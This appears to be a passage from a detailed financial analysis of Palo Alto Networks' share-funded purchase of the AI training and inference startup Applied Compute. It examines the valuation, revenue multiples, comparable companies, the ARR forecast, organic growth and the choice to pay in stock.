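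Neither company has said when the sale talks began, but some contact about a sale probably took place before Applied Compute announced its funding round. The two sides probably signed on 17 November, and a buyer normally needs several weeks to examine a target's contracts, finances and software and negotiate an agreement, though a determined buyer can move faster. Palo Alto had also compared Applied Compute with eight other providers when it was looking for help with its own models.

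If the talks did overlap, Applied Compute had good reason to finish the round. With the $350 million, the company could refuse a low offer and keep operating if Palo Alto withdrew. The new valuation also gave the sellers a recent price to bargain up from.

The jump is less surprising if it took 69 days than if it took 16. Press reports put the valuation at $1.3 billion on 21 January and $3.25 billion on 10 September, a 2.5-fold rise in 232 days. At the same compound rate, it would have risen another 31 percent in the 69 days to 18 November, to nearly $4.3 billion, but only about 7 percent in 16 days. Part of the rise to $3.25 billion was the new investors' cash, and excluding it lowers the 69-day increase to 27 percent.

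A startup's value need not keep growing at its recent pace, and the dates are only when reporters learned of each price. Still, most of the 38 percent increase could reflect the time that passed between September and November, rather than a dramatic change of opinion in the two weeks before the sale. Applied Compute's reported run-rate revenue doubled between August and November, and the investors who agreed to $3.25 billion by early September may have seen only part of that growth.

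### What a funding round measures

The $3.25 billion valuation was based on what investors paid in November for about a tenth of Applied Compute, whereas Palo Alto is buying the whole company. Palo Alto will be able to move the researchers onto its own products, set prices and choose which customers to pursue, which the November investors could not do with their stake alone.

Buyers usually pay extra for that power, and the excess over the price of a small stake is called a control premium. For listed US companies, it is commonly between 20 and 40 percent. Palo Alto's 26 percent premium for CyberArk was in that range, and its 38 percent premium for Applied Compute would be near the top of it.

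However, the comparison is loose. Any investor could buy CyberArk's shares on the public market. In a startup's funding round, the founders pick a few investors and negotiate one price, and they may accept less than the highest offer from someone they want on the board. Konrad reported that soon after the June 2025 round at $100 million, other investors expressed interest at $200 million and $500 million. If something similar happened in autumn 2026, a small stake in Applied Compute was already worth more than the $3.25 billion valuation implied, and the true control premium was below 38 percent.

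The number of shares can also distort the comparison. A post-money valuation usually counts shares set aside for future employees but not yet granted. In a sale, those ungranted shares normally disappear, and the owners of the remaining shares divide the whole price. If ungranted shares made up 5 percent of Applied Compute's total, a 38 percent higher price for the company would mean about 46 percent more for each remaining share.

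Some headline valuations combine several deals. Gimlet Labs, another AI startup, raised $300 million in three parts, or tranches, in 2026 at a valuation of about $3 billion, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*. When a startup sells tranches at different prices and announces only the highest valuation, its investors paid less on average than that valuation implies. There is no sign that Applied Compute split its round this way. If half of its $350 million had come in at $2.5 billion and half at $3.25 billion, the average price would correspond to a valuation of about $2.8 billion, and Palo Alto's offer would be about 59 percent higher.

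### Preferred shares and the Gornall and Strebulaev study

Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The most important is the liquidation preference, which entitles investors to get their investment back from a sale of the company before common shareholders receive anything. Investors can usually take their percentage of the sale price instead. A post-money valuation prices every share as if it had the newest investors' rights.

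A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a startup will eventually sell for either $3.25 billion or $500 million, with equal odds. A new investor pays $350 million for 10.8 percent of the shares and has the right to be repaid first. In the good case, those shares are worth $350 million. In the bad case, the investor takes the first $350 million and the other owners share the remaining $150 million. Leaving interest aside, $350 million is a fair price for the shares, because the investor gets that amount back either way. The startup would announce a valuation of $3.25 billion. The average of the two outcomes is $1.875 billion, so the announced figure is 73 percent too high.

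*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), by Will Gornall of the University of British Columbia and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford, measured this effect for 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev took each company's share terms from its legal filings and built a model, similar to those used to price stock options, in which the company's value moves randomly until a sale or stock market listing. The model calculates what each class of share would receive in each possible outcome. They then used it to find the total company value at which the newest shares would be worth exactly what investors had paid.

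On average, the reported valuations were 48 percent above the model's values, and 14 companies' valuations were more than double. Under the model, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Common shares were overvalued by 56 percent on average. The biggest differences came from unusually strong rights, such as a guaranteed return if the company went public or priority over all other investors.

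The payments company Square was one of their examples. It raised $150 million in 2014 at a reported valuation of $6 billion and promised the new investors a 20 percent gain if it went public. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the company was worth about $2.2 billion. When Square went public in 2015, it sold shares at $9, below the $15.46 those investors had paid, and had to give them extra shares to make up the difference.

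The size of the overstatement depends on the model's assumptions. The right to be repaid first is worth more when a company's value is likely to swing more. The 2020 model also left out later funding rounds, in which new investors can dilute earlier ones or gain priority over them. Gornall and Strebulaev added such rounds in a 2021 paper, *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds*, and still found that new preferred shares were worth more than common shares.

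Applied Compute has not published the rights attached to its November shares. If it is a Delaware corporation, as most venture-backed startups are, its charter would list the main rights, and anyone can order a copy from the state. If the $3.25 billion valuation was overstated by the study's average of 48 percent, the company was worth about $2.2 billion, and Palo Alto agreed to pay roughly twice that.

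That is probably too extreme for Applied Compute. A fast-growing startup with many willing investors rarely has to promise them a guaranteed return. The ordinary right to be repaid first inflates the valuation much less, but still somewhat, especially when a company's future is this uncertain. At a sale price of $4.5 billion the right hardly matters, because investors with ordinary terms would get more by taking their percentage, and every share would then receive the same amount. The value of the whole company therefore probably rose by somewhat more than the headline 38 percent.

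## What would justify paying 45 times run-rate revenue?

Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $4.5 billion for a company with about $100 million of run-rate revenue, a multiple of 45, compared with 32.5 at the $3.25 billion valuation of the November funding round. The actual multiple is probably a little lower, since Arora put run-rate revenue at "north of $100 million" on the earnings call. Subtracting the company's roughly $500 million in cash and prepaid computing from the price lowers the multiple to about 40.

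At today's sales, Palo Alto would need far longer than 45 years to earn back its $4.5 billion, because profit is smaller than revenue. Buyers pay a multiple as high as 45 because they expect sales to grow. If Applied Compute's sales grow tenfold, the same price will be 4.5 times revenue.

Palo Alto may have paid a lower multiple of revenue than the venture investors did. The investors had probably agreed to the $3.25 billion valuation by early September, when the latest public estimates of run-rate revenue, from Open Source For You and AI Engineer, were about $50 million. That valuation is 65 times the estimated revenue, though the investors may have seen newer numbers. Palo Alto's price was 38 percent higher, but reported revenue had doubled, so the multiple fell to 45.

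### What the run-rate figure leaves out

Run-rate revenue depends on which period a company annualizes. If Applied Compute multiplied a single month's revenue by 12, a one-off $1 million training project in that month would have added $12 million to its run-rate revenue. At 45 times revenue, that project would account for $540 million of the price. Golechha did not say which period the $100 million figure was based on.

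The split between training and inference revenue also matters, because training projects end, while inference brings in money for as long as the customer uses the model. If half of the $100 million came from training projects that customers will not repeat, recurring revenue would be $50 million, and Palo Alto would be paying 90 times that.

However, inference is expensive to provide. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which are mostly computing costs for an AI supplier. Palo Alto Networks had a gross margin of 75.2 percent in its latest quarter. *Together AI*, a report by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimated Together AI's gross margin at about 45 percent in 2024. That estimate is old and concerns a different company, but Together AI, like Applied Compute, trains and runs open models. At a 45 percent margin, Applied Compute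 would keep $45 million of its $100 million in run-rate revenue, and the price would be 100 times gross profit. At Palo Alto's margin, the price would be about 60 times gross profit.

Arora said Applied Compute already has three-year contracts for computing capacity. These guarantee a supply of chips, which is valuable when chips are scarce, but the company must keep paying for them even if customers leave. Palo Alto will carry that risk if most customers pay by the token or sign for a year.

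Several of Applied Compute's best-known customers also buy from its competitors. Converge Digest lists Clay and Mercor among the customers of Baseten, which runs open and custom models for businesses. Together AI names Cognition as a customer in *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026). Shopify uses models fine-tuned on Fireworks, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. These companies probably use different suppliers for different jobs, and may well buy more from all of them. But they already have other suppliers they can turn to if Applied Compute raises its prices or loses its best researchers.

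Nvidia and Shopify are investors as well as customers, so their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by companies with no stake. Applied Compute has a few dozen customers, and what each one pays is not public. Losing one could cut revenue by a tenth or more.

### The operating figures from November

Applied Compute said alongside its November funding round that it processed more than a trillion tokens a day, that its customer numbers had more than doubled since the previous round, and that 40 percent of customers used both training and inference.

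Applied Compute's trillion tokens a day, or about seven trillion a week, is a modest volume in this market. Fireworks says it processes 25 trillion a day, according to Activant Capital. Sail, a much younger rival, launched its inference service in March 2026 and was processing trillions of tokens a week by late June, Fortune (2026) reported. A new supplier with good engineers can apparently reach a similar scale to Applied Compute's within months, which suggests that token volume alone is not worth much.

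Revenue per token supports the same conclusion. If Applied Compute earned all of its $100 million run-rate revenue from a trillion tokens a day, it would charge an average of 27 cents per million tokens. Some of the revenue comes from training, so the average price of inference must be lower. The trillion tokens could also include those that models produce while practicing tasks in reinforcement learning, which customers may pay for in other ways.

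The growth in customers is hard to judge without a starting number. A company with 100 or fewer staff that trains custom models probably had few customers in April, so the number may have risen from, say, 20 to 40. Still, reported run-rate revenue doubled in about three months, while the number of customers took about seven. Either existing customers were spending more or the new ones were larger, and both would be good signs.

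The 40 percent figure is probably the most useful of the three. A customer that trains a model with Applied Compute and then runs it there keeps bringing in revenue after the training project ends. Most customers do not yet do this, so Palo Alto could increase sales considerably by persuading existing customers to run their models there.

### How other companies compare

The nearest precedent among Palo Alto's own deals is Chronosphere, whose software tracks how well a company's applications are running. Palo Alto agreed in 2025 to buy it for $3.35 billion, about 21 times its annual recurring revenue of roughly $160 million. At that multiple, Applied Compute would have cost about $2.1 billion.

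Baseten is closer to Applied Compute's line of work. Sacra's *Baseten* estimates that the company's annualized revenue reached $600 million in March 2026, up from $200 million in December. Baseten raised $1.5 billion this year at two valuations, $11 billion and $13 billion, or about 18 and 22 times the March revenue. Its revenue was growing so fast that a gap of a few months between the estimate and the funding round could change those multiples a lot.

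General Compute has about as much yearly revenue as Applied Compute but a far lower price. It buys specialized chips, installs them in leased space and sells inference by the token. Nexithon Technologies' *General Compute Raises $100M to Sell Inference by the Token* (2026) reports that it raised money in October 2026 at an $800 million post-money valuation. A single customer worth more than $100 million in ARR secured the round, so the valuation is about 8 times the annual revenue from that contract alone. General Compute would probably lose most of its revenue if that customer left.

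Some other companies have been valued at similar multiples. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* puts the chipmaker Cerebras at about 45 times its 2025 revenue and Groq, which Nvidia effectively acquired in December 2025, at 40 times.

| Company | Main business | Price or valuation | Revenue measure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Compute | Training and inference | $4.5 billion, purchase | $100 million, run-rate | 45 |
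| Chronosphere | Software monitoring | $3.35 billion, purchase | About $160 million, ARR | 21 |
| Baseten | Inference | $13 billion, funding round | $600 million, estimated run-rate | 22 |
| General Compute | Inference | $800 million, funding round | Over $100 million, ARR | Under 8 |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $23 billion, funding round | $510 million, estimated 2025 revenue | 45 |

Growth does not explain why Applied Compute's multiple is twice Baseten's. By Sacra's estimate, Baseten's revenue grew about twentyfold in the year to March. Applied Compute's revenue doubled in three months, which would be sixteenfold growth if it continued for a year. Size may explain part of the difference, because a company with $100 million in revenue has more room to multiply it than one with $600 million.

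Cerebras and Groq are poor comparisons. They design chips, which take years and a lot of money to copy, while a competitor can set up an inference service much faster. The Cerebras multiple is also based on a full year of sales. Applied Compute cannot have earned $100 million in the past 12 months, since its run-rate was half that in August. If it billed $40 million over the year, Palo Alto is paying 112 times that amount.

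Customer concentration does not always lower a company's price. Investors paid 45 times sales for Cerebras even though one customer, the university MBZUAI, supplied 78 percent of its 2025 revenue.

Many young AI companies disclose too little to be compared. Gimlet Labs had revenue of "eight figures" in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Six months later its valuation was about $3 billion, so its revenue multiple could be anywhere from 30 to 300.

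Chronosphere is the only other software business in the table that was bought outright, and Palo Alto Networks bought it too. Investors in Baseten and General Compute bought small stakes and paid no control premium. Adding a 40 percent premium would raise Baseten's multiple to about 30, somewhat narrowing the gap with Applied Compute's 45.

Palo Alto would also have needed far more shares to buy one of the larger suppliers. Together AI was worth $8.3 billion in July, and investors valued Modal, another AI cloud company, at $15.75 billion in October (Deutscher, 2026, *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation*). Baseten, at $13 billion, would have cost almost three times as much as Applied Compute before any premium. If Palo Alto mainly wanted researchers, it had little reason to pay for a large inference business.

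### Can it reach $1 billion by fiscal 2029?

Palo Alto Networks expects Applied Compute to add more than $1 billion of ARR by fiscal 2029, which ends on 31 July 2029. To grow tenfold in the 2.7 years between the announcement and that date, Applied Compute's revenue would have to multiply by about 2.3 each year. If Palo Alto meant the start of that fiscal year, Applied Compute would have only 1.7 years, and its revenue would have to multiply by 3.9 each year.

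Applied Compute's run-rate revenue has just doubled in three months, so growing 2.3 times a year would be a sharp slowdown. At its recent pace, it would pass $1 billion in ten months. Baseten grew from about $30 million to $600 million in a single year, by Sacra's estimate, so the market can support this kind of growth. It would still be exceptional for Palo Alto, whose fastest-growing product ever, the AI security product Prisma AIRS, took five quarters to approach $170 million in ARR.

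The forecast also starts from run-rate revenue and ends with ARR. If only $60 million of today's revenue comes from repeating contracts, ARR must grow almost seventeenfold, or by a factor of 2.8 each year. Palo Alto will have some freedom in what it counts toward that ARR, because when it sells security software and model training in one contract, it has to decide how much of the price to assign to each.

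Palo Alto's purchase of Chronosphere is an encouraging precedent. Palo Alto said ARR from its observability products, which include Chronosphere, rose about fourfold in the year to October 2026. If that growth started from Chronosphere's $160 million, ARR is now about $640 million, and the price Palo Alto paid has gone from 21 times ARR to about 5 times. But roughly $100 million or more of the increase came from one AI lab that switched from another supplier, and Palo Alto may not find a customer that large for Applied Compute.

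The table compares the price with three possible levels of ARR in July 2029. The last column assumes that shareholders want a return of 15 percent a year, since they could have put the $4.5 billion to other uses. At that rate, the business would have to be worth about $6.6 billion after 2.7 years.

| ARR in July 2029 | Growth per year from $100 million | $4.5 billion divided by ARR | Multiple needed for a 15% yearly return |
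|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.3 times | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| $500 million | 1.8 times | 9 | 13 |
| $250 million | 1.4 times | 18 | 26 |

The price would look cheap if Applied Compute met the forecast, and reaching half the forecast could still be enough to justify it. The kind of business Applied Compute becomes matters nearly as much as how fast it grows. At the reference price, Palo Alto's own shares trade at about 19 times the revenue it expects in fiscal 2027. If investors valued Applied Compute at the same multiple in 2029, it would need ARR of about $345 million to give shareholders their 15 percent return. If they instead treated it as an ordinary seller of inference and applied General Compute's multiple of 8, it would need about $820 million.

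These calculations leave out what Palo Alto will spend after closing. It plans less than $3 billion of capital spending through fiscal 2030, mostly on chips and servers, to build more than 100 megawatts of computing capacity. The purchase price and this spending total up to $7.5 billion, or 7.5 times the forecast ARR. Some of the equipment will serve Palo Alto's own security products. The company would presumably spend less if demand were weak, since Golechha said it would build in stages to meet demand it could see.

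Golechha also expects the deal to lower Palo Alto's operating margin by up to one percentage point in fiscal 2027 and up to two points in fiscal 2028. One point of the $14.5 billion in revenue the company forecasts for fiscal 2027 is $145 million. Two points in fiscal 2028 would be $290 million if revenue stayed flat, and more if it grew. He expects the margin to recover in fiscal 2029, the year of the $1 billion forecast. Palo Alto's margin targets exclude pay in shares, so any stock awards that keep the researchers from leaving would be an extra cost.

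### Arora's case for buying

Arora starts by saying that Applied Compute came out ahead of eight other providers when Palo Alto sought help with its own security models. This is good evidence of skill because Palo Alto needed the work done, but it is still the judgment of a buyer defending a purchase. Harvey, another demanding customer, however, chose Fireworks for its most important model.

A company can hire the best supplier without buying it, and Palo Alto could have remained a customer of Applied Compute for a tiny fraction of $4.5 billion. Arora answered that too few people have worked at the level of the leading AI labs. He told analysts that adding Applied Compute's employees to Palo Alto's staff would be a win even if the company did nothing else with the deal. For 100 people, the price comes to $45 million each, or $40 million after subtracting the cash and prepaid computing. Those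 people can resign, and better security products would have to bring in a great deal of extra revenue to cover the price.

#### Training and supervision together

Arora gave a more specific reason to own the business. Palo Alto's existing AI security relies partly on fixed rules, such as filters that catch known ways of tricking a model. He said an incident this year at Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, convinced the company that rules could not anticipate everything an AI agent might try, so Palo Alto would need a second model to watch the agent and stop it from misbehaving. In his view, nobody can build a good supervisor for an application that someone else trained, because an outsider does not know how the application should behave. He concluded, Alspach reported, that Palo Alto could supervise AI well only if it also trained models.

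If that is right, Applied Compute could sell something that Fireworks and Baseten do not. Each customer would pay once to train its application and again for the model that supervises it. Security products usually have higher margins than inference, so this would also improve the gross margin.

But the argument goes too far. Palo Alto already sells Prisma AIRS to more than 1,000 customers, many of whom presumably use closed models that Palo Alto did not train. Arora himself cited OpenAI's decision to give four outside organizations early access to its models to study how they behave. Those organizations did not train the models, but they have deep access and expert staff. Palo Alto could seek both without becoming a training company.

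Selling both also creates a conflict of interest. A team that supervises a model it trained has a reason to overlook its own mistakes. Companies hire outside auditors to avoid much the same problem, and some customers may prefer a supervisor from a separate supplier.

Boolani, the Citi analyst, asked whether Palo Alto could stay neutral among AI companies once it competed with some of them. Arora replied that the industry first needed one product that worked from end to end, as Apple's do, with a single vendor finding a company's AI systems, directing their traffic and understanding their behavior. A neutral product could come later. That strategy is coherent, but it means Palo Alto would be less neutral in the meantime, as Boolani's question suggested. Palo Alto could lose business as a result, since its observability business has one very large AI lab as a customer.

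#### The shift to open-weight models

Arora told analysts that open-weight models had grown from under 5 percent of token traffic to more than 60 percent in a year. He did not say whose traffic this was. It might be that of Palo Alto's own customers, whose AI traffic the company inspects, or the figures might come from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models and publishes usage data.

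If the figure comes from OpenRouter, it probably exaggerates the shift. Activant Capital estimates OpenRouter carries only 5 to 10 percent of the world's AI tokens, and says its users are disproportionately startups and people running early experiments. Even that share looks too high, because Activant also says Fireworks' 25 trillion tokens a day are about nine times OpenRouter's volume. Together, these figures would give Fireworks 45 to 90 percent of all AI traffic, which is hard to believe when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve so many people.

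OpenRouter's data also has a gap in the other direction. OpenRouter does not host fine-tuned models, the kind Applied Compute makes, which account for 95 percent of Fireworks' tokens. Activant expects large companies to move toward open models, but most of them buy through the big cloud providers, so their choices do not appear in OpenRouter's data.

Open models' share of tokens is also much larger than their share of spending. According to an estimate in The Star's *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution* (2026), a task costs a fifth to a seventh as much on Together AI as on a closed model. If prices per token differ by the same ratio, open models with 60 percent of the tokens receive about 18 to 23 percent of the spending. That would still be a large increase from a year earlier, when their 5 percent share of tokens would have been worth about 1 percent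 of the spending.

Palo Alto argues that large companies will pay more for security. Dina reported the company's claim that no large provider offers open-weight models securely today. Activant's account of the market makes that claim doubtful. According to Activant, OpenEvidence, which makes AI tools for doctors, runs billions of requests a week through fine-tuned models on Baseten, across every major healthcare facility in the United States. Hospitals are cautious buyers with strict privacy rules. Palo Alto may offer better security than Baseten, but its competitors have already won customers who care about security.

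#### Could it "dwarf" cybersecurity?

Arora said that, if the bet works, the new business "could be bigger than what we do today." He expects the AI industry's revenue from tokens to pass $1 trillion a year by 2029. The $1 billion forecast would be a thousandth of that, but almost any forecast would be a small share of $1 trillion, and Applied Compute still has to win each customer from larger companies.

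Applied Compute's revenue would have to grow 145-fold to match the revenue Palo Alto expects this fiscal year. If it multiplied by 2.3 each year, that would take almost six years, assuming Palo Alto's cybersecurity revenue stayed flat.

John DiFucci, an analyst at Guggenheim, said the business was very different from Palo Alto's existing one and asked whether Arora had experience with computing on this scale. Arora joked that he had made a career of doing things he had no experience in, then said Palo Alto could begin with rented capacity and Applied Compute's existing contracts. Palo Alto wants 100 to 150 megawatts, which he said it could get from cloud companies without becoming an expert. This seems realistic, since General Compute, a company worth $800 million, plans to deploy 75 megawatts in early 2027 alone.

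Arora added that he would have to worry about expertise if the business needed gigawatts. It would probably need them to outgrow cybersecurity. Palo Alto plans on roughly 100 megawatts and $1 billion of ARR. At that ratio, $14.5 billion of revenue would take about 1.5 gigawatts and, at up to $3 billion per 100 megawatts, as much as $44 billion of capital spending. Cheaper chips or a larger share of revenue from security could reduce both figures substantially. Without such changes, Palo Alto could not keep its spending as light as Golechha promised and also build a business much larger than its current one.

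## What does Palo Alto's 39 percent revenue growth have to do with the deal?

Palo Alto Networks reported 39 percent revenue growth for the quarter to 31 October 2026 on the same afternoon that it announced the purchase. The figure includes none of Applied Compute's sales, because Palo Alto does not own the startup yet. The growth matters to the deal mainly because Palo Alto is paying in shares, and strong results support the share price. But by a rough estimate, more than half of the growth came from companies Palo Alto had bought within the past year.

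### The quarter to October 2026

Palo Alto's revenue was about 4 percent above the $3.31 billion analysts expected, according to *Palo-Alto-Networks-Aktie* (2026), a report by the German stock-news site AktienCheck. Adjusted earnings of $1.05 per share also beat the $0.97 forecast.

| Measure | Quarter to October 2026 | Quarter to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,445 million | $2,474 million |
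| Adjusted operating income | $1,059 million | $746 million |
| GAAP operating income | $96 million | $309 million |
| GAAP operating margin | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $1.05 | $0.93 |
| GAAP earnings per share | $0.57 | $0.47 |
| Adjusted free cash flow | $1,937 million | $1,713 million |

GAAP is the standard set of US accounting rules. Palo Alto's adjusted profits leave out several costs that GAAP includes, mainly employees' stock pay and acquisition costs. Adjusted operating income rose 42 percent while GAAP operating income fell by more than two-thirds, so the quarter looks excellent or poor depending on the measure.

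Acquisitions explain a good part of the gap. When a company buys another, it records the target's technology and customer relationships as assets and amortizes them, which means charging their cost against profit over several years. Palo Alto's amortization of acquired assets was $281 million in the quarter to July 2026, up from $37 million a year earlier, according to Palo Alto Networks (2026). The Applied Compute purchase will add to these charges after it closes.

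GAAP net income nevertheless rose to $482 million, because Palo Alto recorded a one-time tax benefit of $457 million. Before tax, it earned only about $25 million.

Next-generation security ARR, Palo Alto's preferred measure of growth, rose 66 percent to $9.73 billion. It covers the company's newer products and excludes hardware, older subscriptions and professional services.

### Does the new forecast include Applied Compute?

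Palo Alto raised its fiscal 2027 revenue forecast from $14.10–$14.20 billion to $14.52–$14.57 billion, an increase of $395 million at the midpoint. About $140 million of that increase comes from first-quarter revenue above the company's forecast.

The new forecast probably doesn't include Applied Compute, though neither AktienCheck nor secwatch.observer specifies this. Palo Alto left its forecast for the adjusted operating margin at 29.5 percent, although Golechha expects the purchase to lower the margin by up to one point this fiscal year. The company's past practice also suggests that it leaves out pending deals. In November 2025, with the CyberArk and Chronosphere purchases still pending, it forecast revenue of $10.50 billion to $10.54 billion for fiscal 2026, as Parameter reported. Actual revenue was $11.48 billion, and the two acquired companies account for most of the difference.

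Including Applied Compute would change little anyway. If the deal closes between February and April 2027, Palo Alto will own the startup for three to six months of the fiscal year. At a run-rate of $100 million, the startup would add $25 million to $50 million of revenue. Even if the run-rate doubled before closing, Applied Compute would account for at most about a quarter of the $395 million increase.

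### How much of the growth did Palo Alto buy?

Organic growth is growth without the help of recent acquisitions. Palo Alto bought Chronosphere by the end of January 2026 and CyberArk on 11 February, so both contributed to the latest quarter and neither to the quarter it is compared with. The last combined revenue figure that Palo Alto Networks gave for them was $388 million, for the quarter to April 2026. Their contribution to the October quarter has to be estimated from three parts:

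- Idira, the main part of CyberArk. In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 1 September, Golechha put its fiscal 2026 revenue at $1.26 billion, counting the months before the purchase, and its growth at 21 percent. If revenue rose steadily through that year, Idira took in about $293 million in the quarter to October 2025. Alspach reported growth of 23 percent since then, which gives about $360 million.
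- CyberArk's certificate business, which Palo Alto now counts in its network segment. It contributed about $85 million in fiscal 2026. If that covers the 171 days after the purchase, a full quarter brings in about $46 million.
- Chronosphere. Palo Alto's observability ARR passed $500 million by the end of July and was probably near $640 million by the end of October. The average of the two, divided by four, is about $143 million.

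The acquired businesses together contributed about $550 million in revenue, or about 57 percent of the $971 million increase. Without them, Palo Alto's revenue would have been about $2.9 billion, and growth would have been 17 percent instead of 39.

An error of $50 million in the estimate would move organic growth by two percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 15 and 19 percent. The estimate leaves out CyberArk's professional services and some smaller purchases, such as Koi and Portkey. Including them would lower organic growth slightly. For the quarter to April, the same method gives about $387 million, compared with the disclosed $388 million. That match is partly luck, because it relies on a guess that observability ARR averaged $250 million that quarter.

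| Quarter to | Reported growth | Growth without CyberArk and Chronosphere |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 16% | 16% |
| January 2026 | 15% | 15% or slightly less |
| April 2026 | 31% | 14% |
| July 2026 | 34% | About 15%, estimated |
| October 2026 | 39% | About 17%, estimated |

Reported growth more than doubled within a year, while organic growth hardly changed. Organic growth may have risen slightly since April, but the difference is within the estimate's margin of error.

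Organic growth is a harsh measure in one respect, because it leaves out any improvement Palo Alto made to the businesses it bought. Much of the fourfold rise in observability ARR, for example, came after the Chronosphere purchase. A pro forma comparison treats the acquired companies as if Palo Alto had owned them in both years. Adding about $370 million to the year-earlier revenue to account for them gives pro forma growth of about 21 percent.

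Palo Alto's own forecast implies a similar rate. It expects about $3.54 billion of revenue in the quarter to January 2027, which leaves roughly $7.56 billion for the following six months. That is 18 percent more than in the same six months of 2026, when Palo Alto already owned Chronosphere and, except for the first ten days, CyberArk. Growth will therefore fall below 39 percent by spring, even if Palo Alto meets its forecast.

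The 66 percent growth in next-generation security ARR will shrink for the same reason. Palo Alto expects this ARR to reach about $11.5 billion by July 2027, up 26 to 27 percent over the year. Most of the slowdown, which AktienCheck lists as a risk, occurs because the July 2026 figure already includes both acquisitions. Eberly's *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2* reports 28 percent organic growth in this ARR in the quarter to January 2026.

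#### A reason to keep buying

Arora rejects the idea that Palo Alto buys companies for growth. "M&A is not a strategy," he told analysts in September, when one asked about further large purchases. He said Palo Alto builds its own products first, but sometimes the market shifts and another company turns out to have chosen the right technology, so Palo Alto buys that company to get the technology to customers sooner. On the same call, 11 weeks before the Applied Compute announcement, he named the spread of open-weight models as the newest such shift.

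That account fits this deal well, but Palo Alto also has a financial reason to buy. It aims for $20 billion of next-generation security ARR by fiscal 2030. Reaching that from $11.5 billion in July 2027 requires growth of about 20 percent a year for three years. If Applied Compute supplied $1 billion of the total, the amount Palo Alto forecasts for fiscal 2029, the rest of the company would need to grow only about 18 percent a year. Management has not given this as a motive, and $1 billion is a small part of the target. Still, Palo Alto's older businesses grow at about 17 percent, so the target will be easier to reach with a startup that has just doubled its revenue in three months.

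### Why pay in shares?

Palo Alto's shares cost roughly $200 in July 2025, before news of the CyberArk talks. They had reached $300.01 just before the company reported results in June 2026, according to Barchart. The $337.16 reference price was another 12 percent higher and valued the company at about $277 billion.

At $200 a share, a $4.5 billion purchase would have taken 22.5 million shares and diluted existing shareholders by 2.7 percent, compared with 13.35 million shares and 1.6 percent at the reference price.

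Even if Palo Alto issues fewer shares, paying in stock is cheaper than paying in cash only if the market overvalues those shares. If they are worth exactly what they trade for, $4.5 billion of shares costs existing shareholders $4.5 billion. If a share is really worth $250, the 13.35 million shares would cost them $3.3 billion. If a share is really worth $400, the cost would be $5.3 billion, and Palo Alto should have used cash. Investors therefore sometimes take a purchase in stock as a hint that the buyer's managers consider their shares overvalued.

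A high share price has a clearer effect on reported earnings. At the reference price, Palo Alto's shares trade at about 79 times the adjusted earnings per share it forecasts for fiscal 2027, so each $100 of new stock carries a claim on about $1.27 of yearly earnings. If Palo Alto spent $100 of cash instead, it would lose about $3.12 a year in interest after 22 percent tax, assuming the cash earns 4 percent.

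Leaving aside Applied Compute's own profits or losses, paying in stock would lower adjusted earnings by about 7 cents per share over a full year, compared with about 17 cents for paying in cash. But one year's figures understate the cost of stock, because the new shares carry a permanent claim on profits that Palo Alto expects to grow, while the interest on a given sum of cash stays much the same from year to year.

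#### The case for cash

Palo Alto could have paid in cash. It had $7.9 billion in cash and investments at the end of July 2026 and generated $1.94 billion of adjusted free cash flow over the next three months. Free cash flow is the cash a business produces after paying for equipment and other long-term assets. Palo Alto's adjusted figure also excludes acquisition costs, litigation payments and some spending on its headquarters.

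Palo Alto's adjusted free cash flow was 56 percent of revenue in the October quarter, but that overstates its margin for a full year because the first fiscal quarter is unusually strong. In fiscal 2026, the first quarter supplied 39 percent of the year's adjusted free cash flow, and the full-year margin was 38.4 percent. In September, Palo Alto forecast a 38 percent margin for fiscal 2027, which works out to about $5.4 billion on the revenue it then expected. The $4.5 billion price of Applied Compute equals about ten months of that cash flow.

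The 56 percent margin was also down from 69 percent a year earlier. AktienCheck attributes the fall partly to CyberArk-related costs. That is doubtful if it means the costs of the acquisition itself, because Palo Alto adds those back when it calculates the margin. The acquired businesses' lower profitability is a more likely cause. Golechha said in September that they had much lower operating margins as independent companies.

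Paying cash would have spared existing shareholders dilution and let them keep all of the gain if Applied Compute succeeded. With stock, the sellers receive 1.6 percent of that gain and of everything else Palo Alto earns. Directors who were sure that Palo Alto's shares were undervalued would have had a strong reason to prefer cash.

Reports of the deal give no reason for paying in stock, so the motives can only be inferred. Paying cash would have used more than half of Palo Alto's July cash balance just before it starts spending up to $3 billion on computing capacity. Stock also gives Applied Compute's founders and researchers a stake in Palo Alto, which may help keep them there. Some sellers may also have asked for stock, since it can defer their taxes.

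Sellers who accept shares are investing in Palo Alto, at least until they can sell, so the difference between 39 percent growth and 17 percent matters to them. At the reference price, they are paying about 19 times expected revenue for Palo Alto's shares, which is a lot for a business growing at 17 or even 21 percent.

#### What the buyback can offset

Palo Alto's $1 billion buyback authorization would cover about 3 million shares at the reference price, less than a quarter of those it plans to issue. Buying back all of the new shares at that price would cost $4.5 billion, so Palo Alto would in effect be paying cash for Applied Compute.

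The $1 billion buyback authorization would not offset even one year of Palo Alto's share-based pay, let alone the Applied Compute shares as well. The company recorded about $1.7 billion of share-based pay and related charges in fiscal 2026, equal to about 5 million shares at the reference price.

Palo Alto could afford a larger buyback, since the October quarter's free cash flow would cover the full $1 billion almost twice. But if it chose to pay for Applied Compute with stock because it considered its shares expensive, buying them back at the same price would make little sense. Extending the buyback to the end of 2027 gives it time to wait for a lower price.

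### What did the market think?

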